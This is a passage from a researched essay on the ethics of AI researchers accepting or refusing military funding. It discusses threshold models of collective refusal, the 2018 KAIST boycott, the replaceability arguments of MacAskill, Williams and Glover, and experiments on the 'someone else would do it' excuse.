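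Kuipers showed that a researcher can refuse military funding and still have a successful career. He supervised 32 doctoral students at the University of Texas and five more at the University of Michigan. His example is useful to students considering refusal, but it may make refusing look safer than it is, because reporters seldom profile people who turned down military money and then had to leave research.

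### Who could learn something?

**Colleagues** can take a refusal as a sign that someone they respect objects to military money, and an acceptance as a sign that such money is normal. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) argues that even grants for basic research bring universities and the military closer together and make the relationship seem ordinary. It describes AI researchers as "implicated" in weapons development, meaning that they contribute to it and benefit from it without controlling it. The paper advises researchers to avoid military money when possible, but recognizes that junior researchers have less freedom than tenured professors and that international students may face extra risks.

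**Students** see who pays for the lab they join. Emily Hamner, a research assistant of Nourbakhsh's, told The Village Voice that his refusal of military money wasn't why she chose his lab, but that she was glad not to be working on a "killer robot".

The agency learns most from a refusal that comes with a reason. If a researcher says, "I would accept if I could publish failed tests", the program manager can change that term, but if the researcher objects to the military as such, the manager can only look for someone else. When a researcher accepts, the manager concludes that the terms are good enough, even if the researcher privately dislikes them.

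**Other funders** may hear about a refusal without any public statement. Steve Huntsman, a mathematician at a defense contractor, wrote in the comments on Leinster's post that program managers at civilian and military agencies talk to each other and move between organizations. A foundation might see a refusal as a sign of independence, or it might learn only that the researcher needs money. If the researcher accepts the grant, other funders learn that a demanding agency thought the work worth funding.

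Many Americans may see a researcher's refusal as unpatriotic. Baez cited a 2020 poll in which 72% of Americans expressed high confidence in the military, far more than did so for newspapers or big business. Accepting a grant can also improve the military's reputation, and one reason Potter gave for refusing was that he didn't want the military to get credit for his work.

Foreign governments can learn little about American policy from one professor's refusal, because the professor doesn't speak for the government. They might infer from acceptances that the military has access to good researchers, but a rival might find a program to make military AI more reliable either reassuring or threatening. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* warns that even deliberate signals can confuse some audiences.

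### Ten researchers and one refusal

One refusal can lead to others. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes how, using the idea of a *threshold*, which is the number of others who have to act before a person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if no one else has, and someone with a threshold of 3 waits for three others.

Suppose ten safety-minded researchers have offers from the same program and can see who refuses. In the first group below, the researcher with a threshold of 0 refuses first. The researcher with a threshold of 1 then refuses, which brings the total to two and meets the next researcher's threshold. This continues until all ten have refused.

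| Group | Thresholds | Average threshold | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken chain | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| A gap after the first | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Nobody to start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second group differs by one person, who needs to see two refusals instead of one. Nobody is willing to go second, so only one person refuses. In the third group, everyone would gladly join a single colleague in refusing, but nobody will go first, so all ten accept. An official who sees this might wrongly conclude that none of them objects to the program.

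In general, a chain reaches everyone only if, at every stage, more people have had their thresholds met than have already acted (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*). The second group fails this condition after one researcher refuses, because no one else has a threshold of 1 or less.

In the first group, the first refusal leads nine other people to refuse. The agency might replace the first team with an equally good one, leaving the research unaffected, but it would still face nine more refusals. Replacing all ten teams would be harder, and the agency might prefer to change its terms.

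But a chain of refusals also multiplies the loss from refusing. In case A of the earlier invented examples, the project was useful and declining was worse than accepting by 5.5. If all ten researchers were in that position and each refusal lost the same amount, the chain would lose 55. If it led the agency to adopt better terms worth 100, the net gain would be 45. A refusal that nobody followed would lose 5.5. The first researcher should then refuse only if the chance of a full chain is at least 11%, assuming that otherwise nobody follows.

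The example also shows why private refusals have so little effect. If the researcher with a threshold of 1 declines by email and tells no one, the others still see only one refusal, so the chain stops even though two people have refused.

Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups whose members sometimes acted a little before or after reaching their thresholds, and found that the result depended much less on a single gap in the thresholds. In the second group, a busy researcher with a threshold of 2 might refuse early and restart the chain of refusals. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so researchers in a field with only a handful of specialists can't count on it.

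People also change their minds. Some physicists left nuclear weapons work after the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the atomic bomb program, later said that they grew restless after about six months and that almost all came back to government research because it was "just too exciting".

Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike, and the same is probably true of junior researchers considering whether to refuse a grant. One documented exception, involving only two people, is Baez's student Joe Moeller, who left the DARPA project before Baez did because he was uncomfortable working for the military and missed teaching. Baez gave Moeller's departure as one reason for quitting.

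### The KAIST boycott

In 2018 a group of AI researchers protested a new research center at KAIST, a leading South Korean university, and got a public response within a day. KAIST had opened the center with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and Korean media reported that the center would join a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, organized the protest letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in Ariel Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018). Its 56 signers came from 30 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Kuipers.

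The signers promised not to visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president gave an assurance that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They said they had already asked for this assurance and not received it. The institute published the letter on April 4. On April 5 the president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied that KAIST intended to develop such weapons and promised that it would not research them. The signers ended the boycott on April 9, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) also reported.

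The earlier request had failed, so the publicity probably led KAIST to respond. But the boycott secured only a promise. It did not close the center, and the announcement that ended it mentioned no change in KAIST's partnership with Hanwha. If Shin was right that the university had never planned to build such weapons, the boycott changed only the university's public statements. Thephrase "meaningful human control" is also open to interpretation. Still, anyone who later found KAIST developing such a weapon could cite the promise, which gives the university more reason to keep it.

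Most of the researchers who signed the letter gave up little, since few of them had probably planned to visit KAIST. Under signaling theory, their signatures were therefore weak evidence of conviction. The letter worked more like a threat, because a university needs contact with leading researchers and KAIST could not replace Hinton or Bengio with runners-up. KAIST could also end the boycott without giving up much. By contrast, a researcher who declines a DARPA grant withholds work that the agency may be able to get from someone else, and often makes no demand in return.

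Walsh hoped the boycott would add urgency to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which were due to resume the following Monday. Those talks worked by consensus, so a few governments could block any action. There is no sign that the boycott changed their positions.

### Did mathematicians respond?

In December 2020 Jade Master, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, called on mathematicians to stop letting the military benefit from their work. Master argued that the Defense Department wants access to the mathematical community as well as its theorems, and that it funds mathematics partly to make itself seem normal in that community.

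Leinster's post about the article drew 60 comments in under three days. One reader praised the example of Alexander Grothendieck, a great 20th-century mathematician who left his research institute around 1970 after discovering that it took military money. The reader had concluded that if Grothendieck could refuse such money, anyone could. A refusal can therefore influence someone 50 years later, at least when the person refusing is that famous.

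Master's call also prompted people to declare their support for the military. Mike Shulman, one of the blog's hosts, wrote that he was proud of his military funding and was speaking up so that readers wouldn't think the hosts all agreed. Huntsman answered that the department had "nothing to lose from your disengagement" because abstract mathematicians gave it nothing useful. No commenter said the article had persuaded them to give up a grant.

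John van de Wetering raised the counterfactual argument two months later, after Master (2021), in *The Responsibility of the Scientist Today*, shared an essay by Grothendieck with other mathematicians and computer scientists. He conceded that the argument might not hold while few people refuse, but expected it to matter once many did.

Fabrizio Genovese replied that scientists could stop inviting people who took military money to conferences. Such pressure would make accepting a grant less attractive, which would lower everyone's threshold for refusing and could let refusals keep spreading where they would otherwise stop. It would also make each refusal less informative, because some people would refuse only to avoid being shunned. Master had earlier taken the gentler position that the community should not cut off colleagues with military grants.

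Some mathematicians organized. *The Just Mathematics Collective* (Leinster, 2021) describes a new international group that asked mathematicians to sign a statement about their community's ties with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. In January 2023, around ten of the group's members and ten other activists carried a banner into the career fair at the world's largest annual mathematics meeting, according to Middle East Eye's *'Math minus militarism'*. They wanted to stop the NSA, the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, from recruiting there. The protest came two years after Master's call and was very small relative to the size of the profession.

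### Could refusing send the wrong message?

After a refusal, a program manager may conclude that safety researchers are hostile to the military, and may stop approaching them. Some advice to researchers would reinforce that impression. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia suggest that those who can't avoid military money should consider ways to "sabotage" military agendas through collective action. An official who reads that might become suspicious of grantees who have no such plans. Officials treated even Anthropic's conditions as a threat, although the company wanted to keep working with the Pentagon.

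Accepting a grant could send the more useful message that AI safety matters to national security. Huntsman, who had sat in on funding meetings, described program managers as go-betweens who present academic research to their superiors. A manager with a respected safety team in the program can make a better case to those superiors, and machine-learning researchers who had ignored AI safety might take it more seriously.

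But an acceptance is hard to interpret, because a team that cares only about money would accept too. A team that asks for an outside test of its results, and is prepared to lose the award over it, gives better evidence that it cares about safety. Joanna Bryson took another approach and explained her decision publicly in *Why I took military funding* (2016), so readers can judge her reasons. She argued that any society needs security to survive, and that one source of security is convincing potential attackers that an attack isn't worthwhile.

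A public statement is weak evidence of conviction when it requires little sacrifice, whether the researcher refuses defense funding or accepts it. A researcher who would never be offered defense funding gives up nothing by pledging to refuse it, and officials claimed that most signers of the missile defense pledge were in that position. One commenter on Leinster's post suggested that mathematicians with Air Force grants state in their papers that the Air Force's aims are not their own. They would give up almost nothing by doing so, so the statement would be weak evidence of how strongly they objected.

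The documented responses to refusals come mostly from colleagues, employers and universities. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite worker campaigns, including one at Google against Project Maven and another that they say helped force Microsoft to reduce its ties with the Israeli military. Those workers pressured their own employers, who needed their labor. There seems to be no public record of a US defense agency changing a research program because one researcher turned down a grant, and no published study measuring whether such a refusal makes colleagues more likely to refuse.

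## If someone else would do the work anyway, is accepting it right?

Suppose a researcher knows that if she declines a grant, the agency will give the money to a less careful team for the same project, and more people will be hurt as a result. Philosophers have disagreed for about 50 years over whether this makes it right to accept.

### What would the people at risk want?

MacAskill's defense of controversial careers starts with the people the work might harm. Suppose Sophie, his imaginary graduate, becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Carbon dioxide harms everyone a little, wherever it comes from. If Sophie's work releases no more of it than her replacement's would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. MacAskill thinks the world's poorest people, if they understood this, would all ask her to take the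 job.

In many jobs, though, a different worker would harm different people. A trader who speculates on wheat may make food prices less stable, and a replacement would make different trades and hurt someone else. For these jobs, MacAskill offers another condition, that the harm must be a side effect the worker foresees but doesn't intend. A job can be defensible if it meets either condition.

MacAskill compares a trader who does less harm than her replacement would to someone who diverts a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. She has a reason to take the job even if she donates nothing. If she does as much harm as the replacement or more, the good she does has to be much greater than the harm. He accepts that bombing a munitions factory to end a war early can be right even though some civilians will die, but not that it would be right to kill 100 civilians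 to save 101.

A safety-minded researcher on a military project is more like the trader than the engineer. Two teams that build the same system will leave different faults in it, and those faults will endanger different people. Someone who dies because of the careful team's mistake might have lived if the careless team had won the grant, so the researcher can't promise that accepting it will leave nobody worse off. But if the careful team lowers everyone's risk, the people in danger would have reason to prefer that team before anyone knows whom the faults will hurt.

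The condition about intention rules out very little. A researcher who builds a detector for corrupted training files doesn't want anyone to get hurt, but neither does a chemist who develops nerve gas only to keep a worse chemist from doing it. Because the condition applies only to the worker's own aims, it permits both projects, even though nerve gas is made to kill people.

MacAskill ranks careers by how strong the altruistic reasons for choosing them are, and he says he isn't discussing what anyone is obligated to do. So even if he is right, a researcher who declines the grant may have done nothing wrong.

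### Schindler's factories

MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the Nazis. Schindler used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill thinks Schindler should have stayed even if he could have escaped and saved a much smaller number. Anyone who believes it is always wrong to work for an immoral organization has to explain why Schindler was right.

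The Schindler example is a better argument for George taking the job, since he would slow down weapons research, than for most applicants accepting defense grants. Schindler did more good than his replacement would have because he did the work badly, whereas a safety-minded researcher hopes to do it well.

Schindler could point to 1,200 people who were alive because of him, but others used the same premise to excuse terrible acts. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites Robert Jay Lifton's interviews with German doctors who had selected prisoners for the gas chambers at Auschwitz. The doctors often said the killing would have gone on whether or not any one of them took part. That may well have been true, but it doesn't excuse them.

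### The hitman

Imagine a hitman is about to shoot someone and is certain to succeed. A bystander shoots the victim first, collects the fee and gives it to charity. The victim would have died a moment later anyway, so nobody is worse off, and the charity is better off. Most people would still say the bystander committed murder.

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in hiding losses at the energy company Enron, said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused to go along. But he added that this didn't excuse him, just as a murderer isn't excused because someone else would have done the killing.

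MacAskill doesn't defend working as a hitman. He calls such careers "reprehensible", but considers jobs in the arms industry merely "controversial". But the bystander seems to meet his condition that no victim is worse off. MacAskill models that condition on another of Williams's stories, in which a traveler called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot 20 villagers. If Jim shoots one of them, the soldiers will free the other 19. MacAskill thinks Jim should do it, and even Williams wrote that "the utilitarian is probably right in this case".

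If the bystander's donation saved 19 lives, the numbers would be the same as in Jim's case, so something else must explain why the bystander's act seems so much worse. This may be because Jim rescues people from the same soldiers who threaten the victim, while the bystander uses a killing to raise money for an unrelated purpose. By that standard, a researcher who makes a dangerous military system safer resembles Jim, and one who takes weapons work to pay for a separate safety lab is closer to the bystander.

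*If you want to do the most good*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog at Oxford, objects that replaceability sets no limit on what a person may do. MacAskill had argued that a morally sensitive person could hardly bear to do a reprehensible job, and that doing one would damage philanthropy's reputation. The post replies that people who do terrible things often think of themselves as good. The drug lord Pablo Escobar, for example, built houses, schools and health centers. The post adds that reputation is a poor guide, since many people dislike bankers while some Mexican teenagers hope to become drug dealers. These replies are convincing, but the post deliberately leaves aside MacAskill's other reasons, which concern harm and integrity.

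The post also warns that people may misjudge the balance of good and harm. A banker can easily count the lives a donation saves, but the harm from banking is hard to measure and feels less personal because many people share responsibility for it. A defense researcher has the same problem, since they can list their safety papers but may never learn how the military used them.

In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that replaceability should count as a reason only for taking controversial jobs, which do harm only indirectly. It would not count for reprehensible jobs, which involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. The post's author agreed that this might work in most cases, but imagined ten hitmen who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. What each of them does still seems reprehensible.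 Military research often divides the work in a similar way. A team that builds one component of a targeting system hurts nobody with that component alone, so Chappell's limit is hardest to apply to the projects where researchers would most want one.

### Can a refusal rest on a mistake?

Williams thought that George's opposition to chemical weapons gave him a strong reason to refuse the job, whatever his rival would do. A utilitarian might call the refusal squeamish, but Williams answered that this charge would persuade only people who are already utilitarians. He argued that moral feelings are part of how people judge what they can live with, and that people who treat them as mere discomfort lose touch with their own morality.

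MacAskill accepts this about George but thinks many people differ from him. Some have no deep commitment against the work, especially students who are still deciding what they believe. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because people who work there usually harm the climate. If she could reduce that harm by taking the job, her deeper commitment would favor taking it.

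MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working at his family's capitalist firm but used the income to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing the job would have.

MacAskill's reply applies to a researcher who objects to defense money only because military AI will hurt people. If accepting the money would mean that fewer people get hurt, that researcher has a reason to reconsider. Kuipers, who refuses all military funding as a public testimony, is harder to persuade. He already accepts that some military projects do good, so evidence about who would replace him couldn't show that his commitment is mistaken, only that it may harm other people.

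### Glover's weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover made that criticism in his 1975 paper *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. The paper begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country didn't do this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would take the job. If this is a good excuse, it also seems to work for hired killers and torturers, because their employers can always find someone else.

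Glover still accepts the excuse in some cases. He rejects a list of absolute prohibitions because nobody has explained how to decide what belongs on it. He also considers a principle he takes from the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said an honest person can refuse to take part in lies even if lies rule the world. Glover admires people who live this way, but he thinks admiring someone's character is different from agreeing with their decision. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think a fine trait had too strong a hold on him. If Jim let 19 people die to protect his own integrity, Glover would think he cared too much about his own virtue.

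Glover thinks the excuse often fails in practice because of side effects. Two of them already appear in the comparison of accepting and declining a grant: the scientist could do more useful research elsewhere, and a principled refusal could influence colleagues. The job can also harm the person who takes it. A scientist who plans to work just hard enough to avoid being fired has to pretend for years, and the habit of lying may spread to the rest of their life. They would look like a hypocrite if they campaigned against weapons research. They may also come to despise themselves, and Glover thinks people need some self-respect to act morally at all.

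These drawbacks apply mainly to people who hope the project fails. A researcher who shares AI Forge's aims has nothing to hide, but one who takes a grant only to keep it from a careless team, and secretly hopes the military never uses the results, would face most of them.

MacAskill also warns that colleagues may gradually change a person's values. He suggests announcing one's intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or trying the job for a year or two. Given the drift Kuipers saw among his colleagues, a researcher might do better to write down, before signing, which changes to the project would make them leave.

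Sometimes the side effects are too small to matter. Glover imagines a scientist with a large family, no influence over colleagues and almost no chance of other work. If refusing would change nothing for the better, Glover thinks we should accept the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway.

### If every team accepts

Suppose ten teams could do a harmful project, and the agency offers it to them one at a time. The first team accepts because it thinks the second would, and any of the others would have done the same. Yet if all ten had refused, the project might never have happened. Philosophers call this an each-we dilemma, in which each person does what seems best given what the others will do, but together they bring about a worse result. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* traces the term to the philosopher Derek Parfit's work in 1984.

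Glover doubts that it helps to ask the natural question, "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes "that". The first team proposes to accept only when an equally qualified team would accept anyway, not that everyone should do harmful research. If everyone followed the team's rule, the results would be the same as when one team follows it. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be safer if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had.

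Whether the collective problem defeats the argument for accepting therefore depends on the other nine teams. Suppose each of the ten would refuse if its refusal stopped the project, and all of them know this about each other. The tenth team has nobody after it, so it refuses. The ninth knows that the tenth will refuse, so it refuses too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The argument then fails because its factual premise, that someone else would do the work, is false for every team.

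The premise is also false if every team would refuse but wrongly believes that the others would accept. The project then goes ahead because of a misunderstanding, which the teams could prevent by talking to each other.

The case is different if the other teams would join a collective refusal but will accept the grant if nobody organizes one. The first team is then right that refusing alone would achieve nothing, but the ten teams still have a reason to coordinate. They could sign a pledge in which each promises to refuse once all ten have signed, so that no team has to give up a grant before the others have committed to refusing too.

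If even one capable team has no objection to the project, the other nine can't stop it. They can only affect who does it, so the collective problem gives them no reason to refuse. This is probably usual in large competitions, such as the one for missile defense money in 1986. A joint refusal is more likely to succeed in a small specialty like AI control. But defense money is also most likely to pay for useful safety work there, and a joint refusal of useful work would be a loss.

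### Small shares of a large harm

Refusals can matter even if they don't stop a project. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people and each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, if each refusal makes a weapons program slightly slower or more expensive, a researcher who accepts can't say that accepting makes no difference.

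Other outcomes, such as election results, have a sharp threshold. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) describes the resulting puzzle, in which the result is bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference. One answer, which Kagan helped to develop, is to multiply the harm by the chance that one person's act will trigger it.

Suppose the ten teams now decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will choose, and the project goes ahead if any team accepts. The project would do 100 units of harm, and a team that accepts gains 1 unit of good. If each of the other nine has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is about 0.2%. Accepting then adds only 0.2 units of expected harm, which is less than the gain. If each of the others has an 80% chance of refusing, accepting adds about 13 units, so the team should refuse. The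 break-even point is a 60% chance that each of the others refuses.

Critics point out that this approach can lead to inaction when action seems called for. At 50%, all ten teams could calculate correctly and accept, and the harmful project would go ahead. Refusing also becomes more worthwhile if it makes other teams more likely to refuse. Glover calls such self-reinforcing effects "spirals" and counts them among the side effects people most often underestimate.

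Fairness may matter too. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip voting in an election that your party will win anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes, replies that people who care about fairness think it is wrong not to do your part even when nobody else has to do more. If nine teams turn down money to stop a project and the tenth takes the money, the tenth seems to act unfairly on either view, because it makes the others' sacrifice useless.

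### Eight people and eight mice

Glover concludes that even when the excuse that someone else would do it anyway is sound, it may sometimes be better not to advertise it, because people may also use it when it is unsound. He deliberately hid this conclusion at the end of his paper. One of his examples was British arms sales to South Africa. In 2016, when members of Parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, Boris Johnson told them that other Western countries would happily take over with "nothing like the same compunctions". Falk and colleagues suspect that claims like Johnson's are often just excuses.

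An experiment with 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, tested how the excuse that someone else would do it anyway affects behavior. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to receive €10 and have a mouse killed, or receive nothing and let it live. They had watched a video of mice dying from gas. The other 128 made the same choice in groups of eight, without communicating. Each person who chose the money got €10, but if even one person in a group chose it, all eight of the group's mice died.

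Among people who decided alone, 46% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, and every group lost all its mice. People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were much more likely to take the money. Most group members overestimated their influence. Given the actual refusal rate, the chance that all seven others would refuse was about 0.2%, yet half the participants put it at 10% or more.

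The groups had the same collective problem as the ten teams. Falk and colleagues estimated that the death of eight mice bothered the average participant as much as losing €71, so a joint refusal would have been better by the participants' own standards. In a second experiment, people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. People again chose more selfishly in groups, and the effect grew with repetition. When people decided in turn, almost nobody donated after learning that someone earlier had taken the money.

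Social norms may limit people's use of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In a series of experiments, Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people act more selfishly when someone else could take the selfish option if they don't. The 2017 version of the study, which has the same title, reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but did when no such norm existed. The published version says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm having this effect.

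*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) describes a market experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which people agreed that it was wrong to use the excuse that someone else would do the same thing, but used it anyway. Danzer and Holzmann asked 2,369 Germans to choose between purchases such as a cheap flight and a cleaner but more expensive train ride, with real money at stake for some of them. People were more likely to fly when told that someone else might take the seat, and the effect was even stronger when they were told that the seat might stay empty. Holzmann (2026) reports that both excuses significantly increased selfish choices and made people think such choices were more common and more acceptable. A researcher who says that a defense grant would otherwise go to waste is using an excuse much like the one about the empty seat.

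These experiments can't show whether the excuse is ever sound. In the mouse experiment, some people refused the €10 even though they were certain the mice would die anyway. A utilitarian would say they gave up money for nothing, while Williams might say they kept their integrity, and the data fit both views. The choice to kill is also hard to judge, because the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment. People who chose to kill therefore left the mice no worse off, but they learned this only afterward.

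The results do give researchers a reason to distrust their own reasoning, since people find the excuse more persuasive when they stand to gain money from it. A researcher could ask someone with no stake in the grant to judge the case, or consider whether they would accept the same argument from a colleague who wanted money for a project the researcher thought was wrong.
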